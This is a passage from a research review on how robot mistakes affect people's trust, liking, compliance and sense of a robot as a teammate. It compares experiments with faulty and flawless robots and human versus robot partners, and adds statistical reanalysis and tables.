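After visitors had seen it work well or badly, the Hertfordshire robot made four strange requests. It asked them to throw away a pile of their friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. Salem and colleagues found that the robot's earlier mistakes made no substantial difference to whether people complied.

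The type of request did make a significant difference, particularly whether its effects could be undone. Pouring orange juice into a plant pot can't be undone, unlike putting letters in a bin, yet 27 of the 40 visitors poured the juice, according to Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (2022).

Forty people are too few to show that mistakes have no effect on compliance. If 20 people met each version of the robot, and 27 of the 40 poured the juice, the smallest statistically significant split would be 17 against 10. The faulty robot could therefore have cut compliance from 16 people (80 percent) to 11 (55 percent) without producing a significant result. Still, many people followed a request they thought odd, including some who had just watched the robot make mistakes.

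Visitors' explanations of their behaviour had little to do with how well the robot worked. Salem and colleagues analysed their written comments and classed 26 of the 40 people as in "autopilot mode", because they said they had simply followed instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave this way. Six expressed regret. Some visitors saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and some brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

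People will do strange things when an experimenter asks. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), all but three participants agreed to hit a robot with a mallet, although many did not want to. Their reasons included the influence of authority, curiosity about how the robot would break, and the belief that the experiment required it.

Washburn and colleagues offer a related explanation. A volunteer has already granted a small request by agreeing to take part, and people who have done so are more likely to grant a larger one. In a classic experiment they cite, researchers asked housewives to let a survey team into their homes for two hours. A short telephone survey a few days earlier doubled the number who agreed.

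This makes compliance a poor measure of trust, although researchers often use it as one. Someone who pours juice into a plant because the robot said so may still think the robot is wrong. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that participants typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system, but that is a leading question. The Hertfordshire visitors, who explained their decisions in their own words, mostly talked about following orders.

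Compliance was even higher when NAO told people to throw blocks on the floor. In the 19 recorded sessions, 17 people threw them and the other two placed them on the floor. But the flawless NAO never gave this order, so we can't tell from this result whether seven other mistakes made people less willing to obey.

A robot's fault can change what people do if it is obvious enough. Washburn and colleagues had students follow a delivery robot around a university library, and on one route it stopped in front of an emergency exit. When it only beeped and waited, nobody opened the door, though several people weren't sure what the beeping meant. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. This was a small demonstration rather than a controlled comparison.

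A student team at Carnegie Mellon University ran a simplified version of the Hertfordshire experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, Kannan, Yu and colleagues used a wheeled robot called Fetch, which brought people soap, a water bottle and an apple, then pointed to where each item should go. The faulty version made obvious errors, such as pointing to the fridge for the soap. A partly faulty version got the first two items wrong and the third right.

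People again complied about equally with the correct and faulty robots. Those with the faultier robots hesitated more, especially before throwing away a full bottle of dish soap, and often looked to the researchers for confirmation. The partly faulty robot received the highest ratings, perhaps because it seemed to be improving, but none of the rating differences was significant. People with the correct robot complained more often about its slowness. Judging from the published averages and test statistics, each group probably had about three people, so this replication adds very little evidence either way.

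### Distance and willingness to use the robot again

Flook and colleagues also asked participants who had met TIAGo whether they would want it as a home assistant, as an office assistant, as a co-worker in manufacturing, or to care for a family member. Its mistakes had no significant effect on any of the four answers. The largest difference was for care, where a mistake would be most serious, but it too could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). These were questionnaire answers about hypothetical jobs, so participants did not have to live with their choices.

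In the Pepper experiment, the researchers used distance as a sign of trust. Participants walked towards the robot until they no longer wanted to get closer, and then the robot drove towards them until they said "Stop" (half did this in the opposite order). People walked closer to Pepper if they had seen it knock things over. But they stopped it earlier when it approached them, at least relative to how close they had come themselves.

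On its own, the first result would suggest that clumsiness increases trust, while the second suggests that it makes people warier. Perhaps both are right, and people were more curious about the clumsy robot but wanted control over how close it came. The groups also differed in their share of women, who made up 13 of the 20 people in the error-free group but seven of the 20 who saw Pepper knock things over. If men and women tend to keep different distances from robots, this imbalance may explain some of the difference between the groups.

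### Why liking, trust and compliance come apart

Part of the disagreement comes from treating every non-significant result as a finding of no effect. The experiments are easier to compare on the scale used above for TIAGo. Most of them used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs each member of one group with each member of the other and counts the pairs in which the first gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Dividing that count by the total number of pairs gives the percentages below.

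| Robot and study | Flawless / faulty group | Rating | Group with higher ratings | Share of pairs | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGo, Flook and colleagues | 34 / 66 | Trust | Flawless | 63% | 0.03 |
| TIAGo, Flook and colleagues | 34 / 66 | Wanted as a carer | Flawless | 59% | 0.12 |
| TIAGo, Flook and colleagues | 34 / 66 | Wanted in manufacturing | Flawless | 52% | 0.77 |
| NAO, Mirnig and colleagues | 24 / 21 | Liking | Faulty | 67% | 0.044 |
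| NAO, Mirnig and colleagues | 24 / 21 | Human-likeness | Flawless | 64% | 0.109 |
| NAO, Mirnig and colleagues | 24 / 21 | Intelligence | Faulty | 53% | 0.723 |
| Baxter, Sarkar and colleagues | 10 / 8 | Trustworthiness | Probably flawless | 74% | Above 0.05 |

Baxter's mistakes may have affected trust more than TIAGo's did. Baxter's trustworthiness scores rose slightly over the session in the flawless group and fell slightly in the faulty one, which suggests that its mistakes lowered trust. With only 18 people, the 74 percent figure could easily be due to chance. But an experiment with groups that small would detect an effect the size of TIAGo's only about 15 percent of the time, so the Baxter result doesn't contradict the TIAGo one. For NAO, the drop in human-likeness was nearly as large as the gain in liking, though only the gain was statistically significant.

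Small samples can't explain everything, though. Liking, trust and compliance depend on different things, so a mistake can change one without changing the others. A NAO robot that repeats the word "yellow" until someone laughs may be more entertaining but no less able to set a LEGO task. A person can also like a robot without wanting it to look after a relative.

The stakes in these experiments were very low. Nobody needed the toy car, and TIAGo's mistakes set people back by only a few simple steps. Flook and colleagues conclude that its errors were merely annoying. Participants also know that a university will not let a robot hurt them, so their ratings may partly reflect trust in the researchers. These problems are hard to fix because, as Salem and colleagues note, an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with a serious risk.

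People seem to become more careful when more is at stake. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, Rossi found that people who interacted with a social robot did not trust its suggestions in a higher-risk scenario. In the Dutch box-moving game, where failures got in the way of earning points, people trusted and liked a failing virtual robot less, which suggests that a mistake is less likely to be endearing when it hinders the task.

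People are probably also more forgiving of a robot's mistakes when robots are new to them. Most of NAO's participants had never met a robot before, and Mirnig and colleagues suspect that fascination made them patient. On average, participants told NAO to grasp the board about four times before giving up. Of the Baxter participants, 72 percent had interacted with robots before, and mistakes did not make them like Baxter more. That fits the novelty explanation, but Baxter also differed from NAO in its looks, its task and its errors.

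People spent about five minutes with TIAGo and 12 with NAO, and the Baxter sessions lasted at most 20 minutes, including the interview, so these results describe first impressions. Rossi found that people judge a robot early and lose more trust if it makes big errors at the start. Guo and Yang's simple trust model doesn't include the order of events, so it can't represent this effect. People might also react differently to a failure after months of use than to one in the first few minutes, and a single short session can't show which reaction is worse.

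The experiments are also not fully independent of one another. Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol co-authored the BERT2, Baxter and TIAGo papers, and Sarkar and colleagues modelled their questionnaires on those from the Hertfordshire house. The Hertfordshire experiment was part of a project called Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, and the BERT2 study was aligned with the same project, according to the University of Bristol. Sharing methods makes the results easier to compare, but the same weakness can then appear in several experiments.

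Kannan and colleagues note that a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance was the most important influence on people's trust in it. The modest effect for TIAGo is compatible with that finding, because even the strongest of several influences can leave a lot of overlap between groups. In 37 percent of pairs, the person who had seen TIAGo make a mistake trusted it more than the person who hadn't.

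The 2026 Melbourne puzzle experiment found a clearer drop in trust by measuring the same people before and after a failure. Its robot's errors also affected the puzzle, while most of NAO's errors only interrupted the conversation.

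## Whether mistakes make a robot seem more or less like a teammate

In 2007, Groom and Nass argued that people could not yet form real teams with robots. Successful teams share an understanding of the task and put the group's needs first, and the robots of the time lacked the human qualities for that. Wynne and Lyons argued in 2018 that a person may see a machine as a teammate regardless of what it can really do, and that this perception, which they called teammate-likeness, may change how the person works with it.

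### What makes a machine seem like a teammate

Wynne and Lyons divide teammate-likeness into six components. The last column below is guesswork about how a mistake might affect each of them.

| Component | What the person believes about the machine | What a mistake might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It can decide and act by itself | Expose its limits, or suggest that it has a mind of its own |
| Benevolence | It means to help | Little if it drops a part, more if it keeps interrupting |
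| Interdependence | Each partner needs the other's work | Weaken this belief if the person takes the work back |
| Relationship-building | It cares about more than the task | Strengthen this belief if the two end up laughing about it |
| Communication | The two can exchange a lot of information | Weaken this belief if the robot falls silent, strengthen it if they talk the mistake over |
| Synchrony | It understands the task as the person does | Weaken this belief if the robot does something unexpected |

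Because reliability is not one of the components, a machine that is often wrong could still score highly if its partner believed it meant well, did a share of the work and understood the task.

To measure these beliefs, Wynne and Lyons wrote 65 statements and tested them on 232 American adults. Each person thought of the most advanced technology they worked with or used regularly, then rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Wynne and Lyons then dropped 16 statements that fit their component poorly, leaving 49. Average scores were near the middle of the scale, so people saw some teammate-likeness in technology they already used. But people tend to keep using technology that works, so these scores are a poor guide to how people would rate a failing machine.

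Autonomy makes an agent seem more like a teammate, but only up to a point. In a preregistered study, *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 94 people judge agents with no, partial and high autonomy. Participants rated how much they and the agent depended on each other, whether the agent had a role of its own, whether it was a team member or a tool, and how strongly they identified with the team. All four ratings were higher for partial autonomy than for none, but high autonomy did not raise them further.

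The results fit a plateau better than the inverted U described in the paper's highlights. An inverted U would require ratings to fall again at high autonomy, but Müller and colleagues found no difference between partial and high autonomy. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent had some autonomy, collaboration and human-like cues mattered more than extra independence.

The experiment did not involve mistakes, but its results suggest that they could matter by changing how much autonomy people give a robot. After a failure, a person may start approving each of the robot's moves or take its tasks away. If this leaves the robot with no autonomy, it should seem less like a teammate, even if the person has already forgiven the mistake. A drop from high to partial autonomy may change little.

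### The tool-or-teammate debate

Ten researchers argued in a paper at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026 that the usual choice between "tool" and "teammate" combines three separate questions. RC Trust, the research centre where two of them work, summarises the argument in its article *Tool or Team-Mate*. The functional question is what a system does and how independently. The experiential question is how people perceive and treat it. The normative question is what role it should have, including who remains accountable for decisions. The answers can differ. For example, an assistant may do a colleague's work and feel like a colleague without being able to take on a colleague's legal or ethical responsibilities.

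Suppose a packing robot puts a glass jar under a heavy tin. Functionally, this is evidence about whether the robot can pack fragile goods. The worker beside it may experience the robot as a clumsy colleague or a broken machine. Either way, the employer still has to decide who checks the boxes and who pays for the jar, because forgiving the robot as one would forgive a colleague does not make it accountable.

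The BritCHI paper is conceptual and has no new data, but an experiment published the same year supports part of it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a working day with an AI system. About 150 of them read a description that presented the AI as either a teammate or a tool. The description made almost no difference to how they saw the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average teammate rating was 2.68 when it was presented as a teammate and 2.56 when it was presented as a tool, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

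People who rated the AI higher as a teammate tended to rate it only slightly lower as a tool (a correlation of −0.21, where −1 would mean perfect opposites). Most people thought it was a useful tool, whatever else they thought of it. So a mistake could make a robot seem less useful without making it seem less of a teammate, and a single scale from tool to teammate might not show this.

People who saw the AI as more of a teammate also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.60) and felt more team cohesion with it (0.80). The second figure is so high partly because the two measures overlap. The teammate measure included the statement "The AI and I together form a social unit", and the cohesion measure included "I have a good relationship with the AI". *Cracking the case together* (2026), a study of people solving a mystery with an AI, also found that those who saw it as a teammate or colleague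 felt more cohesion and had more collaborative and positive conversations. Neither result shows whether people warm to a machine because they see it as a teammate or call it a teammate because working with it went well.

Hoffmann and colleagues' descriptions did not change how people saw the AI, but a label can change what people do. Emma Wiles of Boston University studied managers who reviewed work from an AI. According to ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), the managers caught 18 percent fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. The magazine Success reports that the work was identical in every case. If reviewers normally catch 50 of every 100 errors, an 18 percent drop means they catch 41.

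The two findings are compatible because people might check a "colleague" less closely without really believing it is one. Imagining a working day also differs from reviewing actual work. Wiles's result is worrying for calibration, since a machine labeled a teammate may seem more reliable simply because people inspect its work less.

### Two predictions and the most direct test

One prediction is that mistakes make a robot seem more like a teammate because they make it seem more human. When Lyons and colleagues asked people what would turn a technology they used as a tool into a teammate, humanness was the most common answer. This prediction is close to the pratfall effect, except that people would accept the robot as a partner as well as like it more.

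The opposite prediction is that mistakes make a robot seem less like a teammate, because they show that it can't do its share of the work. Teammates depend on each other's work, so a partner who has to be checked and corrected is a burden. A mistake can also show that the robot has misunderstood their shared goal.

The evidence on these predictions is mostly indirect. The laboratory comparisons of flawless and faulty robots measured trust, liking and human-likeness, but not teammate-likeness. The closest measure was whether people would want TIAGo as a co-worker in manufacturing, and its mistakes hardly changed their answers. Sarkar and colleagues found no significant change in how human the faulty Baxter seemed to the eight people who worked with it, before and after the task. However, an experiment with eight people can reliably detect only a change of more than one standard deviation.

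Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, asked how good a teammate an erring robot was, but they had no condition in which the robot made no mistakes. Their 28 participants built a bench from pipes that a robot arm handed over on request. After at least three requests, the arm failed to grasp one pipe and, on another occasion, picked up the wrong one.

For half the participants, the robot detected a mistake only when they reported it, while for the other half it also watched their faces and listened for reactions. If it detected a possible sign of trouble during or just after a movement, it paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" Both versions apologised and corrected the mistake once they had identified it.

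The robot that asked got a median teammate rating of 5.22, compared with 4.44 for the one that waited, on a nine-item scale from 1 to 7 (*p* = 0.045). Judging from the test statistic, it got the higher rating in about 74 percent of pairs. One participant said the questions "made me feel like it's a teammate". Another, who had felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong, was relieved when it found the mistake itself.

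A robot's response to a mistake can therefore affect how good a teammate it seems. It is less clear whether people valued the robot that asked questions for noticing mistakes. It also talked more, and communication is one of the six components. Participants liked even the questions it asked when nothing had gone wrong, so a robot that asked the same questions at random might have done nearly as well. Because every robot made mistakes, we also can't tell whether a flawless arm would have scored above or below 5.22.

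### Helpful and misleading voices

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether faults make a robot seem more human. The faulty home robot at the University of Hertfordshire seemed less human-like than one that worked correctly, while a robot whose gestures didn't match its words seemed more human-like, even though people did worse at the task with it. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023) suspected that the effect of faults depended on how human the machine sounded.

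Sixty-nine people worked in 20 teams of three or four, and each team had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An audio-only agent called the Puzzle Master joined the call and gave six clues at fixed times. Ten teams got true clues, for example that the octopus curse depended on the separation between the gems. The other ten got false clues, for example that it depended on the gems' sizes. Within each group of ten, five teams heard a voice actor and five heard a computer-generated voice.

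Afterwards, participants rated the agent's human-likeness on five items, for a total score from 5 to 25. The table shows average scores relative to the robotic voice with false clues, calculated from the published regression.

| Voice | False clues | True clues | Effect of true clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic | 0 | +3.53 | +3.53 |
| Human | +2.53 | +1.18 | −1.35 |

The robotic voice seemed more human when its clues were true, while the human voice seemed more human when its clues were false. Ratings of how alive the agent seemed followed the same pattern. An earlier version of the paper, *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023), suggests that people had different expectations of the two voices. The puzzle was hard, and only three of the 20 teams finished it. People may have expected a human-sounding agent to struggle as they did and a computer to know the answers, so an agent that broke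 either expectation seemed less human.

The drop of 1.35 points for the human voice could easily be due to chance, because the published standard errors imply that it has a standard error of about 1.17. The gain of 3.53 points for the robotic voice is about three times its standard error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the quality of the clues affected the two voices differently, but only weak evidence that bad advice makes a human-sounding agent seem more human.

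Seeming human also had little effect on trust. Trust scores did not differ significantly by type of voice, while true clues raised the robotic voice's score by 15.64 points on a scale from 6 to 30. Part of that gain comes from the questionnaire, which included "The Puzzle Master gave helpful clues" as a trust item. Intelligence ratings also depended on the clues, but not significantly on the voice.

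After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had reached, on average, 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with false ones. By the end, the gap was 1.2 and no longer statistically significant. Westby and colleagues suggest that teams realized the agent was misleading them and then ignored it, and they saw several such teams progress quickly near the end. The averages only weakly support this explanation, because the gap barely shrank. It lost significance mostly because the teams' final results varied more.

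The Puzzle Master followed a script and could not answer questions, so Westby and colleagues accept that these were not full human–agent teams. It also consistently gave bad advice, unlike a robot that usually does well and sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who hears six false clues has good reason to stop listening, however human the voice sounds.

### An expressive robot that breaks the rules of conversation

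In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that worked well at first and then began to fail. Fifty healthy adult men each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory at Drexel University, talking with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, half the men met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. The others met a Pepper that used the same words but stayed motionless. Each man had three sessions with his robot, and each session began with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued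 for one he hadn't picked. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking.

In the first two sessions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself. The researchers treat all of these as breaches of social rules, but the illogical arguments were also failures at the task, since Pepper's job was to give advice.

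The researchers recorded activity in the front of the brain with a wearable near-infrared sensor. They also took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, and gave the men questionnaires about trust and rapport. To measure influence, they counted how often a man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

Once Pepper began making errors, its influence fell by more than half, and trust ratings dropped sharply for both versions. Trust fell faster and further for the expressive version, according to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*. Oxytocin rose with both versions, which surprised the researchers because people usually associate the hormone with closeness.

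Errors by the expressive Pepper, but not the motionless one, raised activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to reason about other minds. The loss of trust carried over into behaviour only with the expressive Pepper, where men who trusted it less also followed its suggestions less. The researchers conclude that people took the expressive robot's errors as a breach by a social partner and the motionless robot's errors as glitches.

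That conclusion rests partly on exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers did not set out to test. In these, closer coupling between two prefrontal regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. The whole chain appeared only for the expressive robot. But with about 25 men in each group, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate link in the motionless group. Finding a significant link in only one group does not show that the groups differ. If the correlation in one group were zero, the correlation in the other would have to be at least about 0.53 for the difference to be significant.

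The brain activity also has more than one possible explanation. It may reflect mental effort, because one of the two regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, is active in many kinds of demanding thought, and following an illogical argument is demanding. The motionless Pepper made the same arguments without producing the same activity, which suggests that effort isn't the whole explanation. But the men were also more engaged with the expressive Pepper, so they may have been trying harder to make sense of it.

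In the main experiment, every participant encountered the errors in the third session, after two good ones, so some of the change could have come from tiredness or boredom. Topoglu and colleagues ran additional analyses in which the order varied and the measurements were further apart in time. They describe the support from these as small, though in the expected direction.

The sample was also narrow. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) say they still need to test women, mixed groups, other cultures and other robots. Their sensor did not reach deeper brain regions involved in social processing. Ayaz also owns a small share of a company that makes the sensors.

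A person who stops following a robot that gives bad reasons is relying on it more sensibly, although Drexel University presents the robot's loss of influence as a cost of its mistakes. On this view, the motionless Pepper is the worrying case, because the men reported less trust in it, but the amount of trust they lost did not predict how far they followed it. We cannot tell whether less influence led to better decisions, because there is no right answer to which painting someone prefers.

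The result also seems to conflict with an experiment that de Visser and others published in 2016, which, according to Westby and colleagues, suggested that a mistake damages trust in a human-like agent less than trust in a machine-like one. The kind of mistake may explain the difference. People might be more patient with a wrong answer when a robot has a human-like manner, but interrupting is rude, and they may expect more politeness from a robot that nods and listens.

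People can also hold a robot to a higher standard when it belongs to their own group. In an experiment with 72 people, *The black sheep effect* (2019) found that a disagreeable robot from the participant's own group made a worse impression than an equally disagreeable robot from outside it. Being disagreeable differs from making a mistake, but if the finding extends to social failures such as interrupting, these could hurt people's impression of a robot they have accepted as a teammate more than their impression of one they see as a tool.

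### Seeming human, being liked and being accepted

The experiments suggest that how human a robot seems, how much people like it and how far they accept it as a teammate are related but separate, so one questionnaire could not measure all three. The two predictions assume that they rise and fall together.

NAO's mistakes made people like it more without making it seem more human. The Puzzle Master's voice changed how human it seemed but had no significant effect on trust, which is associated with teammate status in Hoffmann and colleagues' data. Müller and colleagues made agents feel more like team members by giving them some autonomy, so an agent does not have to become more human-like to gain acceptance. Errors by the expressive Pepper seem to have provoked a more social response than errors by the motionless one, but they also reduced people's trust in it.

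Forgiving a robot's mistake doesn't always go with feeling empathy for the robot. In *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had people do a task with an on-screen robot that made a mistake. Their empathy for the robot fell afterwards. The robot's reaction to its mistake didn't affect that drop, but it did affect whether people accepted the mistake.

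None of these experiments measured all three perceptions with both a flawless and a faulty robot, so the argument for treating them as separate relies on comparisons between different machines and tasks. In a direct test, people would work with either a flawless or a faulty robot, then complete Wynne and Lyons's questionnaire and rate the robot's likability and human-likeness. The test would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, roughly the size of the drop in trust that TIAGo's mistakes caused.

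## The same mistake made by a person and by a robot

People may also lose trust in a human who makes a mistake, so a fall in trust after a robot's error doesn't by itself show that they judge robots more harshly. Researchers have therefore had a human and a robot partner make the same mistake and compared how much trust each one loses. The results are inconsistent, even within a single research programme.

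### The perfect automation schema

Many researchers expect the robot to lose more trust than the person because of the perfect automation schema, the belief that a machine either works without fault or is broken. Someone with this belief sees one mistake by a robot as a sign that the whole machine doesn't work, but learns little from a colleague's mistake because they already expect people to make some.

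The 2016 experiment by de Visser and others fits this prediction. People guessed the next number in a sequence with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Alarcon (2021) reports in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that participants trusted the computer most at first but also lost trust in it fastest when its advice got worse.

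*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for the belief. One part measures high expectations of machines, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, the idea that a machine works perfectly or not at all. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the two parts were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after errors. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) reports that answers to items on that questionnaire meant to measure the same thing did not agree well, and presents a new version.

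Trust might also fall more for the robot because people have less experience with robots, so a bigger fall would not prove that they hold this belief. In the Beta model described earlier, suppose a person's starting totals are 45 successes and 5 failures for human instructors, and 9 and 1 for robots. Trust starts at 0.90 for both. After one failure, it falls to 0.88 for the human and 0.82 for the robot, although the person gives both failures the same weight.

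### An honest mistake

Ching Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that trust in the human fell more than trust in the robot. Forty people aged 18 to 27 each built three figures from coloured blocks by following spoken instructions. Twenty took instructions from a person secretly working with the researcher, and the other 20 from Navel, a talking robot with human-like features. The builder couldn't see the target figure and the instructor couldn't see what the builder was doing, so neither could complete the task alone.

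The first figure came out right. For the second, the instructor left out one block and told the builder to lay another flat when it should have stood upright. The instructor then admitted misreading the figure, and the builder filled in a trust questionnaire.

| Average rating | Human, before and after the mistake | Robot, before and after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Good will | 5.39 → 5.22 (−0.17) | 3.36 → 4.54 (+1.18) |
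| Competence | 6.32 → 4.31 (−2.01) | 6.19 → 4.39 (−1.80) |
| Willingness to rely on the partner | 6.10 → 4.35 (−1.75) | 4.71 → 4.34 (−0.37) |
| Overall trust | 5.94 → 4.63 (−1.31) | 4.75 → 4.42 (−0.33) |

Overall, trust in the human fell four times as much as trust in the robot. Guo had predicted a larger loss for the robot, but the probability of that was 0.03 percent under the statistical model.

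Competence ratings changed by nearly the same amount after the human's mistake as after the robot's, and competence is the rating that the perfect automation schema is most directly about. Overall trust is the mean of the three ratings above it, so we can divide the 0.98-point difference between the two falls in overall trust among those ratings. Willingness to rely accounts for 0.46 points, good will for 0.45, and competence for only 0.07.

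It is also unclear whether the mistake raised the robot's good will rating. No group had a second figure that went well, so people may have warmed to Navel as they got used to it. Or they may have liked the way it accepted responsibility. One participant wrote after the first round that the robot didn't seem to care, and one praised it after the second for being willing to take the blame.

The Air Force programme studied mistakes that cost people money. Each participant played a "banker" who lent money to a "runner". The runner, either a human or a robot, collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent money back. All the runner's moves were recorded in advance. The runner did well in the first two rounds, badly in the third and fourth, and well again in the fifth. In the version that tested ability, the runner spent the two bad rounds running into buildings and going to places without boxes,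 and the banker got back only half of the loan.

This failure lowered the robot's trustworthiness ratings significantly more than the human's when people played in the laboratory, but the human's ratings fell more when people played online. The summary of Alarcon's report concludes that people are biased against robots, which fits only the laboratory result. The programme tested 204 people in person and 953 online, but the report doesn't break down these totals by experiment. It also shows the average ratings only in graphs, so it is hard to judge how large or certain either difference was.

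*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller laboratory experiment with the same game, which found no significant difference in ratings. In it, 44 people lent real money to either a human or a NAO robot. They lent less each round, but after the first failure, those paired with the robot lent more than those paired with the human (*p* < 0.05). The researchers had expected people to be more cautious after a robot's poor performance than after a human's.

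The 44 participants were divided among two kinds of partner and three kinds of failure, about seven per combination, and the researchers call the experiment underpowered. It also may not be independent of the Air Force report, which lists the paper among its publications and may include some of the same people in its laboratory results. In those results, the amount of money lent did not differ between partners.

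In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students went on two simulated military patrols behind a virtual guide that was supposed to detect explosives. The guide was a soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, but the person controlling the soldier met the participants beforehand.

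On each patrol, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It did no harm, but ratings of the guide's ability fell from 4.0 to 2.35 for the soldier and from 4.2 to 2.35 for the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating across ability, good will and integrity fell by 1.13 points for the soldier and 1.17 for the robot. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between these drops only if it was nearly 0.9 standard deviations or larger, but the average drops were almost the same.

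### Selfishness, broken promises and deliberate risks

People can also lose trust in a partner because they doubt its intentions. The maze game had two versions in which the runner performed well but the banker still lost money. In the version that tested good will, the runner mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share. In the version that tested integrity, it earned enough to pay what it had promised but kept most of the money.

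In the laboratory, the robot again lost more trustworthiness than the human when it went after the red boxes, but there was no difference between the two when they broke a promise. *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that also found no difference when a partner returned too little money without any visible reason.

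Alarcon suggests that beliefs about machines affect people's judgment only when people can see why a partner has let them down. People can see that a runner is incompetent when it hits walls, but they have no such clue when it withholds money. Another possibility is that participants found a greedy robot confusing because, as Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge, a robot has no use for money.

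Participants rated the human's integrity higher than the robot's after a poor performance, but lower after a broken promise. This pattern would fit a tendency to excuse incompetence in people and selfishness in machines, but it was not statistically significant.

Kox and colleagues tested a more realistic conflict of interests. After the explosion on one patrol, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other patrol, it said it had deliberately chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time. Every participant heard both explanations, in varying order.

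The guide's explanation affected ratings of good will much more than whether the guide was a soldier or a robot. After the guide blamed the sensor, the average rating rose from 3.1 to 3.8. After the guide described the risky route as a deliberate choice, it fell from 3.2 to 2.7. The soldier and the robot finished with identical averages in both cases. The researchers had expected people to be harder on the human for the deliberate choice and harder on the robot for the error, partly because people in earlier studies of moral dilemmas tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

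People also did not come to rate the guide that made the choice as more able than the guide with the weak sensor. Its ability rating recovered from 2.4 to 2.8, while the other guide's recovered from 2.4 to 3.0.

The soldier carried a sensor too, which complicates the comparison. "My sensor was too weak" describes a machine's failure whether the soldier or the robot says it. Some participants blamed the equipment rather than the partner, and one noted that the soldier had trusted his device. The experiment therefore compares a human with faulty equipment to a robot with a faulty part, which is a weaker test of the perfect automation schema than if the human had made the error himself.

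### How a lower starting point can produce a smaller fall

Guo's explanation for the Delft result is that people trusted the robot less to begin with, so it had less trust to lose. A simple rule shows how this could work. Suppose trust starts at *T* and a mistake, taken by itself, would justify a trust level of *e*. The person then moves a fraction *k* of the way from *T* to *e*, so trust falls by

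*k*(*T* − *e*)

Let *e* be 3 and *k* be one half. A human partner who starts at 6 falls by 1.5 points, to 4.5, while a robot that starts at 4 falls by 0.5 points, to 3.5, even though the person judging them treats both mistakes the same way.

A smaller fall can even hide a harsher reaction. If the person moves 80 percent of the way for a robot and only half the way for a human, the robot's rating falls by 0.8 points, to 3.2. That is only about half of the human's fall, even though this person holds the robot to a harsher standard.

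Under this rule, trust can also rise after a mistake if it starts below *e*. This could explain why Navel's good will rating went up. It was two points below the human's before the mistake, and the gap was 0.7 points afterwards. The gap in willingness to rely also narrowed, from 1.39 points to 0.01, with final ratings of 4.35 for the human and 4.34 for the robot.

Where starting levels are known, they fit the results of the other experiments as well:

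| Comparison | Higher trust at the start | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|
| De Visser's number task | Computer | Computer |
| Guo, overall trust | Human | Human |
| Guo, competence | About equal | About equal |
| Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, ratings | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Kox and colleagues, all ratings | About equal | About equal |
| Alarcon, ability failure in the laboratory | No figures given | Robot |
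| Alarcon, ability failure online | No figures given | Human |

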